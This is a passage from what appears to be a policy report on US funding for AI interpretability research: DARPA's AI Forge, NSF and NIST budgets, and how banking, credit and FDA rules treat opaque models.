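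DARPA restricts the programme to universities because it wants to bring new people into national security work, and because companies already have the models and the computers. But some of the people best equipped to build and maintain large software tools work at the excluded laboratories. A university group may produce an excellent prototype and then struggle to maintain it once the student who wrote it leaves.

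The 12-month limit makes this worse. *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation* (Ventsias, 2026) describes another defence-funded project on making AI more reliable, which will receive $7.5 million over five years. That averages $1.5 million a year, the same as AI Forge's first-cycle cap, but the team can plan for five years rather than one. A year is long enough to test an existing method on a new model or turn a prototype into a usable tool, but it is short for DARPA's stated aim of "foundational" research, especially when the lead researcher need only commit a fifth of their time.

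Short projects suit a field where models change every few months, and they let DARPA drop a bad idea quickly. A successful team can also apply again if its next question fits the list at the time. But a university cannot promise a young researcher three years of work on that basis. A 12-month project is also too short to follow its method through certification and into routine use, the stages that would test the adoption hypothesis.

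### When a finding is unwelcome

The rules require a project team to demonstrate its results to the Governing Council. If the team discovers that a model already in use relies on a brittle shortcut, the rules do not require the council to warn the agencies that use it. Nor do they require those agencies to repair the model, restrict it or explain why they continue to use it.

One could object that this is too much to expect of a research programme. DARPA does not run the systems that other agencies deploy, and a grant agreement is a strange place for rules on suspending them. Open licensing also offers some protection, because other people could run the team's tool and see the problem themselves. The guide's aim of giving decision-makers "justified confidence" should also allow for finding that confidence is not justified.

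Still, DARPA mostly writes as though the answer will be yes. It says benchmarks should "support high-stakes adoption decisions", and more transparency should allow agencies to deploy AI "at scale with both speed and confidence". The clearest example is a robustness challenge on systems that keep learning while in use, which an enemy could corrupt by feeding them bad data. DARPA says "the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks" and asks researchers to solve the security problems. If a team concluded after a year's work that nobody could solve them, that finding would be valuable, but it would contradict the premise of the challenge, and no published rule requires any agency to act on it.

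## Science agency budgets and interpretability as a stated priority

AI Forge might give interpretability a few million dollars a year. NSF, one of its three backers, has a budget of almost $9 billion, and a university team that loses the AI Forge competition can apply there for an ordinary research grant. NSF's general budget may therefore matter more to the field than any programme with interpretability in its title. The White House named interpretability as a research priority in July and September 2025, but it asked Congress in both May 2025 and April 2026 to cut NSF's budget by more than half.

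### Requests and appropriations

The president proposes funding in a budget request, and Congress provides money by passing a law called an appropriation. The agency then awards the money to particular researchers, and the awards can fall well short of the appropriation. The table covers only requests and appropriations, in millions of dollars. A dash marks a missing figure. The federal fiscal year begins on 1 October, so fiscal 2026 ended on 30 September 2026.

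| | 2025 enacted | 2026 request | 2026 enacted | 2027 request | 2027 House committee bill | 2027 Senate committee draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, total | 9,060 | 3,903 | 8,750 | 3,963 | 7,000 | 8,830 |
| NSF, main research account | 7,177 | – | 7,177 | 2,982 | – | – |
| NSF, computing directorate | – | – | at least 95% of 2024 level | – | – | – |
| NIST, total | 1,157 | – | 1,847 | 854 | – | 1,100 |
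| NIST, research account | 857 | 757 | 1,249 | 729 | 725 | – |

Most of these figures come from the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), the briefing for a July hearing. The figure for NSF's fiscal 2026 request comes from the agency's *National Science Foundation Summary Table* and excludes visa fees and other money outside the annual appropriation.

Congress rejected the first deep cut proposed for NSF. The bill that funded the agency for fiscal 2026 passed the House by 397 to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15, according to fedbudgetguy's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*. The bill also funded several other departments, so these were not votes on NSF alone. The fiscal 2025 figure slightly overstates what NSF had to spend, because President Trump cancelled $234 million that Congress had designated as emergency money for construction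 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The president had asked for a cut of 56 per cent from the remaining $8,826 million, and Congress cut about 1 per cent.

Congress has not settled the fiscal 2027 budget. The House Appropriations Committee (2026) reported its bill in May, but the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) has only a draft, dated 12 November. The two NSF totals come from *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, a comparison by the Stand Up for Science Foundation, an advocacy group. The comparison also reports that a stopgap law keeps agencies running until 11 December. According to Scientific American, last year's final figures were closer to the Senate's proposals than to the House's. If that happens again, NSF will keep roughly its current budget.

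The computing directorate, which funds most of NSF's computer science, has no line of its own in the appropriation. Congress funds NSF's research through one main account, with instructions on how to divide it. For fiscal 2026 it directed that no directorate should fall more than 5 per cent below its fiscal 2024 level. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, points out that NSF's spending plan puts all six of the older research directorates, including computing, below that floor. Together they lost $860 million, or 16 per cent, although the account as a whole was the same size to the dollar. Social sciences fell by 40 per cent, biology by 27, geosciences by 22 and engineering by 17. Those four all lost more than the average, so computing and the mathematical and physical sciences must together have lost less, and computing probably avoided the deepest cuts.

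Widder says in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* (2026) that he has spent his career making the case for the agency, so he is not neutral. But his figures come from NSF's own plan, and the Senate draft also includes a complaint that the administration ignored the limits on cuts to directorates.

NIST's fiscal 2026 budget included $663 million for one-off projects that members of Congress had chosen, which makes its total appear to jump that year and then collapse. Without those projects, the research account goes from $844 million to a requested $729 million, a cut of 14 per cent. The House committee's figure, which also leaves out such projects, is $725 million, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. So the House committee rejected most of the proposed cut to NSF but accepted the one to NIST's research. The Senate's $1.1 billion, from the Senate Appropriations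 Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, covers all of NIST.

### What researchers received

By mid-September 2026, NSF had made 28 per cent fewer grants than a year earlier, although Congress had cut its budget by only about 1 per cent. The disruption began in the spring of 2025, when NSF had to halt grants that conflicted with the president's executive orders and its director resigned, as Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025) reported. By mid-September 2025, NSF had made about 8,600 awards, compared with more than 10,000 in each of the previous four years. A year later the count was 6,200, according to Quinn (2026), in *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds*. The value of NSF's commitments fell from $8.1 billion to $6.3 billion.

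Much of the gap is money that NSF withheld. Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026) relays a New York Times report that the agency held back $1.4 billion over the year, about a fifth of its main research budget. NSF did not have to return unspent money to the Treasury when fiscal 2026 ended, so some of it may still reach researchers.

NSF also used to spread the cost of many grants over several years, but now mostly pays the full amount at the start, so the same budget covers fewer new projects. *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少* (文, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Nature*, gives this change as one cause of the lowest number of new awards in over 40 years. An NSF spokesperson said the agency was concentrating on larger and longer awards. That aim is reasonable, and it means the drop in the number of grants somewhat overstates the loss to science, but it does not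 explain the $1.8 billion fall in commitments.

New awards fell in every directorate, including computing. The agency-wide counts do not list trustworthy AI separately, so it is much harder to say how many of the missing grants would have gone to it. The same is true of the grants NSF cancelled in 2025. Some AI researchers may eventually benefit. An NSF employee told *Nature* that most of the withheld money was meant for a programme on major research challenges, including AI. Other staff suspected that it would go to X-Labs, a $1.5 billion scheme for large research teams that Widder says is not in the fiscal 2026 appropriation.

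Funding losses outside computing could also weaken the adoption rationale. It relies partly on research into human behaviour, such as whether doctors follow an AI system's advice more sensibly after reading an explanation. NSF's social and behavioural sciences directorate had made only 84 new awards by August, about 11 per cent of its usual number. AI and decision-making were among the few subjects that still received awards. The White House wants to close the directorate and move the grants that fit its priorities elsewhere in NSF. The Senate draft rejects the closure, and the House bill does not mention it.

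NSF has lost staff and much of its old structure. It abolished its 37 divisions and took supervisory jobs away from scientists on loan from universities, and in April 2026 the president dismissed all 22 members of its governing board. These changes may matter as much as money for a young field like interpretability, because the agency needs people who can recognise a good proposal.

### Why the total matters if AI is protected

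For fiscal 2027, NSF requested $655 million for AI, far more than for any of its other priority technologies. This relative priority does not make interpretability funding safe. The House Science Committee notes that all the priority areas, including AI, would receive less than in NSF's fiscal 2025 plan.

Suppose a professor wants to plant known mechanisms in a language model and check whether sparse autoencoders find them. She applies to a general computing programme because her university's usual funder has no interpretability programme. Her best student lives on an NSF graduate fellowship, and they train the autoencoders on a shared national computer. The AI priority might cover her grant, but it would not necessarily pay for the student, who may have started in physics, or keep the computer running.

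Under the fiscal 2027 request, NSF expects to fund 7 per cent of proposals, down from 18 per cent. In 2021 the agency's director told Congress that NSF was funding only half of the proposals that deserved support, so many of the additional proposals it rejected would probably be good ones.

The effect on training could last longer, because a student who leaves research in 2027 will not be available to run an interpretability group in 2035. The number of researchers, teachers and students whom NSF supports directly would fall from over 305,000 to about 94,000, according to the Ecological Society of America (2026). NSF would keep some of the most useful programmes for a new field, including $247 million for graduate fellowships and $150 million for early-career faculty, and it asked for $81.5 million to continue building a large shared computing facility in Texas. This funding would reduce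 the harm but could not support the same number of people.

### The case for fewer priorities

NSF says that in a "constrained fiscal environment" it should spend its money where it has the greatest potential to meet the country's most important needs. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, argues in a report summarised by AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026) that federal funding favours established institutions over individual scientists, and that conventional peer review puts bold ideas at a disadvantage. He also thinks that large private investment has changed the purpose of government research. His remedies include more support for start-ups and independent research groups, and "golden tickets" that let a reviewer recommend an unusual proposal that a panel might reject.

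The scale of X-Lab funding would suit interpretability well. Each team receives $10 million to $50 million a year, so even the smallest annual award would be more than six times the first-cycle cap on an AI Forge project. A team with that much money could employ software engineers to maintain its tools and buy computing on a scale that few professors can afford.

The Ecological Society of America replies that American leadership in technology depends on funding every discipline, and that the request would cut all of them, including computer science. Scott Delaney, who helped found the grant-tracking group Grant Witness, told Quinn that slower grant-making means "fewer scientists doing less science". Widder objects to who pays. NSF's technology directorate, which runs X-Labs, grew by 46 per cent between fiscal 2024 and 2026 while the older directorates shrank. By law, 41 per cent of the directorate's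 fiscal 2025 budget went to small businesses.

The disagreement is largely about whether officials can choose the right projects in advance. In interpretability that looks difficult, because nobody yet knows which methods will work on the largest models. Attribution, probes and sparse autoencoders all have serious known weaknesses. This favours many modest grants to people who disagree with one another, at least until one approach works better than the others. Concentrating the money would be easier to defend if interpretability were guaranteed a share of it. As things stand, the field would share in the cuts to general funding and then have to compete for a place in the AI budget.

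### The missing budget line

No federal budget line seems to be labelled "interpretability". NSF's $655 million for AI covers machine learning, autonomy and "related foci", and pays for education, data, computing and test beds as well as research. NSF's description of the sum does not mention interpretability. The field would receive $13 million if its share were 2 per cent and $66 million if it were 10 per cent. Both shares are guesses, and the published totals do not show which is closer.

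Because interpretability has no budget line, nobody can tell how much the government spends on it, whether spending rose after the Action Plan called for investment, or whether the field did better or worse than the rest of computing when awards fell. A researcher could estimate spending from the summaries of individual grants, but she would have to choose between DARPA's broad definition of interpretability and a narrower one, and she would miss most of the students on general fellowships. Neither the White House nor its critics could therefore prove whether it had honoured the priority.

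### CAISI's budget

CAISI is the clearest case of a stated AI priority backed by a request for more money. According to Federal Budget IQ, Congress directed NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI in fiscal 2026, including up to $10 million to expand that work through CAISI. For fiscal 2027, the White House requested $73 million for NIST's AI work. Almost all of the increase would go to CAISI, whose budget would rise from about $11 million to $27 million. NIST would also gain 34 AI posts.

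The new money is mainly for evaluation, although the Action Plan named the agency as a partner in interpretability research. About $11 million would pay for testing American and foreign systems for capabilities, vulnerabilities and threats to national security. Another $5 million would go to research on frontier models, published evaluations of them, and promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values". Some testers might use interpretability methods, but the White House did not request the money for that purpose.

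CAISI may also struggle to spend the money well. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, and the head of NIST took over temporarily.

### Proposals in Congress

Some members of Congress would rather pay for results, and a Senate bill, the Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025 (S. 3336), proposes prize competitions. Prizes suit interpretability research when judges can check the answer, as when entrants must find a mechanism that was deliberately planted in a model. The government pays nothing to entrants who fail, and it doesn't have to predict which method will work.

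Even if the bill passes, Congress will have to provide the prize money. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised $17.8 billion for NSF in fiscal 2026, but Congress appropriated less than half of that. The House Science Committee approved several bills in June 2026 to put parts of the Action Plan into law, and any new research programmes in them would also depend on Congress appropriating the money. Prizes are also paid after the work is finished. A company could afford to wait, but a university group would first need a grant to pay its students and rent computers.

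## What banking and medical device rules require by way of explanation

Research can speed adoption only if the people who approve a system accept what the research produces. In banking and medicine, those people work under published rules, which opaque systems mostly do not break. American regulators in both sectors mainly look at whether a system performs well, and they have accepted opaque systems on that basis for years. The clearest exception is a 1970s law that entitles people to know why a lender turned them down.

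### How a bank checks a model

Model risk management is the set of procedures by which a bank validates, documents, monitors and limits the models it uses. For fifteen years the main American guidance on the subject was SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it in April 2011. The FDIC, which insures deposits, adopted it in 2017. The guidance was not law, but examiners could criticise a bank that ignored it.

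The consultancy Protiviti (2026) lists three core elements of validation under SR 11-7: conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. Suppose a bank builds a model to predict which of its card customers will stop paying. (The bank and its figures are invented.)

To check conceptual soundness, a validator reads the model's documentation and asks whether the design makes sense, including the choice of data, variables and assumptions. If the model rates people who have been customers for 20 years as very safe, the validator might ask whether staying that long is a sign of reliability, or whether the bank closed unreliable customers' accounts long ago. In the second case, the pattern would fade if the bank stopped closing such accounts.

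Outcomes analysis compares predictions with results. If the model gave a group of customers a 2 per cent chance of default and 5 per cent defaulted, the validator can tell something is wrong without knowing how the model works. Ongoing monitoring repeats these checks as products, customers and the economy change.

Someone other than the person who built the model should validate it. Regulators call this principle "effective challenge", which means criticism from experts who know enough to find faults, are independent enough to report them, and have enough influence to get them fixed.

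Opacity causes trouble mainly at the first step. A validator can read a scorecard with 20 weights and question each one, but she can test a large neural network only by observing its behaviour. Outcomes analysis only partly makes up for this, because a pattern can hold throughout the bank's records and fail later, as the asthma pattern would have done in the pneumonia project. SR 11-7 therefore gave banks a reason to want interpretability, though it did not forbid opaque models.

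### The 2026 replacement

The three agencies replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. They also rescinded the OCC's 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models, among other documents listed in Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the new text, keeps effective challenge and the three elements of validation but applies them more loosely.

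The Federal Reserve and the OCC addressed their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, to every bank they supervised, and the consultancy Management Solutions (2026) notes that it set no minimum bank size. The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year, but the timing now depends on the model and its use. A bank with an urgent need may use a model before validating it if the bank pays more attention to the model's limitations and considers controls such as limits on use.

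The agencies also state that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for departing from the guidance, though they can still act if it breaks the law or manages its models so badly that it becomes unsafe. Examiners therefore have a weaker basis for objecting when a bank does not understand its model.

The most interesting change for the adoption rationale is one sentence about conceptual soundness. In it, the agencies accept that a bank cannot always evaluate a model's theoretical construction, and suggest that other assessments, "such as interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models", may be more practical. This officially invites banks to use interpretability as evidence, which the fourth link in the chain requires.

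The invitation is modest, though. The agencies do not define "interpretability measures", and a bank could reasonably read the phrase to include a chart of how predictions change with income, which requires no access to the model's internals. The alternative, benchmarking, means comparing the model with another one. The validator of the card model could run a simple scorecard on the same customers and investigate those for whom the results differ, and if that satisfied her, the bank would not need a sparse autoencoder.

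The agencies acknowledge that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methods from a bank that buys its model, but they still describe it as sound practice for the bank to understand the model's design and development data, and to monitor its results. A bank that rents a language model may have no access to the model's activations, so even an excellent method for reading them would help only if the vendor used it and shared the findings.

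### The gap for generative AI

A footnote in the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", although it adds that a bank's existing risk management should guide its controls for any tool the guidance does not cover. The text that names interpretability as evidence therefore covers conventional statistical models and machine learning, but not the frontier language models that DARPA is targeting with AI Forge.

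The exclusion could speed adoption by itself. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion column in American Banker, argues that banks' rigid application of SR 11-7 to language models was slowing deployment. If so, the exclusion removed part of the obstacle without anyone learning more about how language models work. But this is one commentator's view, and a bank without guidance to follow may become more cautious. The column also cites a count by Gallagher Re and MIT in which American lawsuits related to generative AI rose by 978 per cent between 2021 and 2025, presumably from a low base, while standard insurance policies left large gaps in cover.

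In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, the agencies promised to ask the public soon about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. They do not seem to have done so by the end of November. On 4 November, the OCC issued a framework for its own examiners without the other agencies. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) calls it the first AI-specific framework from a federal bank regulator. State regulators had issued one for their examiners in September.

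The OCC (2026) tells examiners to judge a system by the consequences of its failure, its autonomy and the quality of human oversight, more than by its technical sophistication. A simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal memos. An examiner who follows this reasoning would worry more about a payment agent with no spending limit, even if its workings are fully understood, than about a drafting assistant that no one can interpret.

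According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), explainability is one of seven factors that help an examiner put a system into one of four risk tiers. The other six are the consequences of a decision, whether anyone can reverse it, the financial or customer impact, autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, and where the system came from. Higher tiers may warrant tighter limits, closer human oversight and more testing. A bank that could explain why its agent released a suspicious payment might therefore face lighter controls, which would make the agent easier to adopt.

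It is hard to say how much this factor supports the case for funding interpretability. The OCC sets no scoring formula, no fixed controls for each tier and no new requirements. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the factor as the ability to "explain or trace" outputs, and a bank can trace a payment with a good log of what the AI agent read, which tools it called and who approved the result.

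The OCC accepts that ordinary validation may not be enough for generative systems. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* gives three reasons: the same prompt can produce different answers, the models change often, and outside companies own many of them. The framework relies mostly on more testing, with hostile inputs, repeated prompts and changing versions of the model. It also includes safeguards such as limits on an agent's permissions and a way to shut it down.

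Banks could answer the questions examiners are reported to be asking about AI without knowing what any feature in the model represents. In June 2026 examiners were asking about vendors, customer data, human oversight and "kill switches", according to Reuters reporting in CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reported that by October they also wanted to know whether banks could track and audit the decisions of AI agents. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, and a list of topics does not show which answers would satisfy an examiner.

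The best official support for the adoption rationale in banking comes from an OCC report of spring 2026. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) recounts that the OCC named "lack of explainability" first among the governance challenges of advanced AI, ahead of data privacy, data poisoning, cybersecurity and validation. The OCC also said in the report that banks might consider using generative and agentic AI for more material financial decisions. It evidently regards opacity as a problem for banks to manage rather than a reason to delay adopting AI.

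### Reasons for refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits discrimination in lending and entitles a rejected applicant to a statement of reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, gives the lender 30 days to notify her. The lender must either include the reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones, and "you did not reach our minimum score" is not enough.

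The official commentary on Regulation B adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. This is close to a legal requirement for faithful explanations, since a plausible reason that played no part in the decision does not comply.

The rule requires a lender to name only the factors behind a decision. The lender can write "length of employment" without saying how or why it counted against the applicant, or describing the computation that turned it into a score. An accurate list of the inputs that mattered could therefore satisfy the rule even if nobody understood the rest of the model. But identifying the inputs that mattered most is harder than it looks, even when the whole model is open to inspection.

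### One formula, two reasons

Take a lender with a completely transparent model:

Score = 700 − 2 × utilisation (%) + 10 × account age (years)

Utilisation is the share of the applicant's card limit that she has used, and account age is how long she has had credit. The lender approves anyone who scores at least 780. An applicant with 80 per cent utilisation and a one-year-old account scores 700 − 160 + 10 = 550, so the lender rejects her and must tell her why.

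To rank the two factors, the lender needs a baseline to compare her with. Suppose the average applicant has 50 per cent utilisation and a five-year-old account, for a score of 650. Suppose also that approved applicants average 30 per cent utilisation and an account age of 15 years, for a score of 790, which narrowly passes.

| Comparison group | Points lost on utilisation | Points lost on account age | Main reason |
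|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 2 × (80 − 50) = 60 | 10 × (5 − 1) = 40 | Utilisation |
| Approved applicants | 2 × (80 − 30) = 100 | 10 × (15 − 1) = 140 | Account age |

The arithmetic is correct in both rows. The points lost on a factor equal its weight times the distance between the applicant and the comparison group, so changing the group can reverse the ranking of factors even when the model and applicant stay the same. Under the official commentary, a lender may compare the applicant either with all applicants or with those whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark.

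A real model may have dozens of factors and, according to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. A sensible lender would list both factors if there were only two, but with dozens, the choice of comparison can decide whether a factor appears in the letter.

The choice also affects what she does next. If the letter emphasises utilisation, she may pay off her cards, which she could do within months. If it emphasises account age, she can only wait. Paying off the cards would raise her score to 710, which is still too low, and she would also need an account at least eight years old to qualify. Both reasons are accurate, but she could not learn this from either, and Regulation B does not require the lender to tell her.

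Better interpretability cannot remove the ambiguity, because the formula is already fully known. Lenders and regulators have to choose the comparison. Feature attribution in neural networks has the same problem, since many of its methods also measure a prediction against a baseline. Feature attribution methods also have the technical weaknesses that turned up when governments funded them.

### Opaque lending models and the withdrawn guidance

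The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) once explained how these duties apply to AI in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), which dealt with credit decisions based on complex algorithms. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the CFPB's position was that a lender cannot excuse itself because its technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand". On this view, a lender that could not work out the specific reasons for a refusal could not lawfully use the model for that decision.

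A year later, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) said that lenders may not get around the problem by using Regulation B's sample form, which lists common reasons for refusal, to tick the nearest box when the real reason is something else. As Cooley's *CFPB Mandates Additional Specificity in Adverse Action Communications* (2023) explains, lenders also may not give a broad reason in place of a specific one.

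Neither circular is in force. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). It withdrew 67 documents in total that day, according to the National Consumer Law Center (2025).

Although the bureau withdrew its interpretation, the Act and Regulation B still require specific and accurate reasons, with no exception for complicated models. NCLC explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court. Lenders no longer have a clear statement of the federal regulator's view, but the regulator is probably less likely to pursue them. A lender worried mainly about enforcement now has less reason to pay for interpretability, while one worried about private lawsuits has about as much reason as before.

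A lender might replace the formula with a language model that reads each applicant's bank statements and recommends a decision. Suppose the model recommends rejecting someone and gives "high card balances" as the reason. That is specific and looks like a proper reason, but it may not describe what the model relied on.

The lender can test whether the balances mattered without looking inside the model, by lowering them in a copy of the statements and running the model again. If the model approves the application, the balances mattered. If the model still rejects it, they may have mattered less than the letter implies, or another factor may have been enough on its own for a rejection. The lender can repeat the test for income, missed payments and any other factor it thinks of.

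Examining the model's internals could help with the last condition. Suppose the model reacted to the name of the chain where the applicant buys food, which is common in poor neighbourhoods. Nobody would think to vary that input. A sparse autoencoder might reveal a feature that responds to such shops, and the lender could switch it off to see whether the decision changes. This could help the lender write an accurate notice and also expose a possible breach of the ban on discrimination. It is about the best use for mechanistic interpretability under the current rules, provided the method is reliable enough to trust in an individual case.

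Most lenders have the cheaper option of using the language model only to extract figures from the statements, then putting those figures into a readable formula that makes the decision. The lender can then take the reasons for the notice from the formula. The lender still has to check that the model copied the figures correctly, which is an ordinary accuracy test. This approach may lose some predictive power, although the readable pneumonia model lost little or none on the data Caruana and colleagues studied.

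### How the FDA authorises AI devices

The FDA asks for reasonable assurance that a medical device is safe and effective, and most of that assurance comes from evidence of performance. Most AI devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can take the De Novo route, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires more clinical evidence.

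Suppose a company wants to sell software that flags possible pneumonia on chest X-rays. It would run the software on scans from several hospitals, compare the results with expert radiologists' readings, and report how many cases the software caught and how many false alarms it raised. It might also test whether doctors read scans more accurately with the software than without it. The company would describe the software's design and training data to the FDA, but it would not have to show which internal computation made the network flag a particular scan.

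As with the asthma error, tests can miss a shortcut that looking inside the network might reveal. If every hospital in the test used a portable scanner for its sickest patients, the network could score well by learning to recognise the scanner. Testing at hospitals that use scanners differently would probably catch this, and so would breaking down the results by scanner type, but only if somebody suspected the scanner.

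In June 2024 the FDA published guiding principles on transparency with the Canadian and British regulators. The principles define transparency as clear communication of a device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. The words "when available" allow for devices whose logic nobody can state. The principles and the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices are both recommendations, and both mainly concern documentation. The draft guidance advises makers to describe the model, its data and its performance in different groups of patients.

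A device maker may want to retrain its software regularly, but a significant change normally needs a new submission to the FDA. Since December 2022, Congress has let the FDA approve such changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it intends to make, how it will make and test them, and their likely benefits and risks.

For the X-ray software, the plan might allow the maker to retrain on images from new scanners and release the update without another submission, provided that the software still catches at least 90 per cent of pneumonia cases in a fixed set of test scans. Comparing the model's internals before and after retraining might reveal that the new version relies on a different pattern, but the FDA does not require this comparison.

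### Software that a clinician can check

American device law has one provision that does reward explanation. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device, so its maker needs no FDA authorisation at all. The software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from a diagnostic test or a monitoring device.
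2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables the professional to independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

The fourth condition gives companies a commercial reason to make software understandable. If two products give the same advice from the same records, but a doctor can check only one, that one can reach hospitals without the cost and delay of FDA review.

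The FDA's current guidance on the exemption dates from January 2026. It recommends that makers meet the fourth condition by stating who the software is for and what information it needs, describing in plain language how the algorithm works and how they validated it, and pointing out anything important about the particular patient, such as missing data. The guidance also relaxes the 2022 policy. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions.

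None of this requires research on model internals, because "the basis" of a recommendation can mean its justification rather than its cause. Suppose a language model advises a doctor to stop one of a patient's two drugs because they interact dangerously. The doctor can look up the interaction, check the prescriptions and decide for herself. Something irrelevant, such as the wording of the nurse's notes, may have caused the model to give this advice, but the advice is still right if the drugs interact and the patient takes both.

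This is an important difference from the rule on credit. A lender's notice must describe what actually counted in the decision, so a good reason that played no part is unlawful. A doctor using exempt software needs a reason that she can check against the evidence, whether or not it moved the model. Better explanations and citations could satisfy the medical condition without any progress in interpretability. (Whether doctors really check, or just accept advice that comes with a reason, is a question for experiments.)

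The exemption also excludes software that analyses images, so the pneumonia software could not qualify even with a perfect account of its internals. Software for patients does not qualify either, because the law requires the user to be a health professional. Software whose advice a doctor must act on immediately is also excluded, because the FDA does not expect her to review the basis for that advice.

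### More than a thousand authorised devices

The FDA's public list of authorised AI-enabled devices had about 1,250 entries in July 2025. It had been growing by more than 200 a year, so the total by late 2026 is probably about 1,500. About three quarters of the devices are for radiology, where the exemption does not apply and makers often use neural networks that nobody can fully explain.

A legal requirement to explain a network's internals would have kept many of these products off the market, so the figure is good evidence that opacity does not prevent approval in medicine.

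The count is weaker evidence on other points. It does not show how many authorised devices hospitals use. It also leaves out products that companies abandoned because they could not produce the evidence, and a few of those might have succeeded with better diagnostic tools. Most of the listed devices do one task, such as finding a bleed on a brain scan, and as late as 2024 the FDA said that none used generative AI. A few thousand test scans can cover most of what a bleed detector will encounter, but no test set covers everything a doctor might ask a language model. Interpretability could therefore matter more for generative AI products than the record so far suggests.

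### Where internals could count as evidence

The table sets out what meets each rule at present and what a reliable study of a model's internals could add.

| Rule | What can meet it now | What internals could add |
|---|---|---|
| Banks: conceptual soundness | Documentation, a comparison with other models, or interpretability measures | A check for patterns that hold only in past data |
| Banks: outcomes analysis and monitoring | Comparison of predictions with results | A diagnosis when performance falls |
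| Lenders: reasons for refusal | A readable model, or tests that change the inputs | Evidence of factors that nobody thought to test |
| FDA: marketing authorisation | Performance tests and documentation | A search for shortcuts that the tests miss |
| FDA: change control plans | An agreed protocol with pass marks | A warning that an update relies on new patterns |
| FDA: decision-support exemption | A plain description and advice that a doctor can check | Little, unless the advice cannot be checked otherwise |

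All of these rules accept evidence other than a study of a model's internals. The requirements to show conceptual soundness and to give reasons for refusing credit are the best opportunities for interpretability, since both concern what a model relies on and not just how often it is right. Both are banking requirements, and the Action Plan's interpretability paragraph does not cover banking. The FDA already has other ways to authorize medical devices.

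Hospitals and banks might have reasons to study a model even when no rule requires it. A hospital might search for shortcuts in the model that the FDA never asked about because it will be treating the patients, and a bank might do the same because it will lose money if the model fails. These reasons could be strong enough to affect adoption. But an advocate who says that regulators are keeping AI out of hospitals and banks because nobody can explain it should be able to name the rule, which is difficult outside consumer credit.

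In consumer credit, a funder could also test fairly cheaply whether interpretability helps. Researchers could train a lending model with a known hidden factor and have it reject a thousand fictional applicants. They could then compare the notices lenders would write using input tests alone with those they would write using the model's internals as well. If the second set named the hidden factor much more often, the research would have produced something a lender's lawyers could use.

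## Results of explainable AI funding from 2016 to 2022

From 2017 to 2021, the US agency DARPA ran Explainable AI (XAI), a large programme to make AI more usable by making it explainable. DARPA's reason was much the same as the one it now gives for AI Forge. Because XAI has ended, it is the nearest thing to a completed test of the adoption rationale.

The XAI programme clearly produced papers and software, and it partly succeeded in improving on earlier methods. There is little public evidence on whether systems in military or commercial service came to use its methods, and none that could settle whether organisations adopted more AI as a result.

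### The 2016 call

DARPA's call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), argued that AI systems would be less effective if they could not explain their decisions, and that explanations would help users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" them. DOT&E's *XAI* (2022), from the Pentagon's testing office, gave the same reason but referred to "future warfighters" instead of users. According to Nextgov's *DARPA Wants Artificial Intelligence To Explain Itself* (2016), DARPA believed that people would not make full use of AI until they trusted it not to fail.

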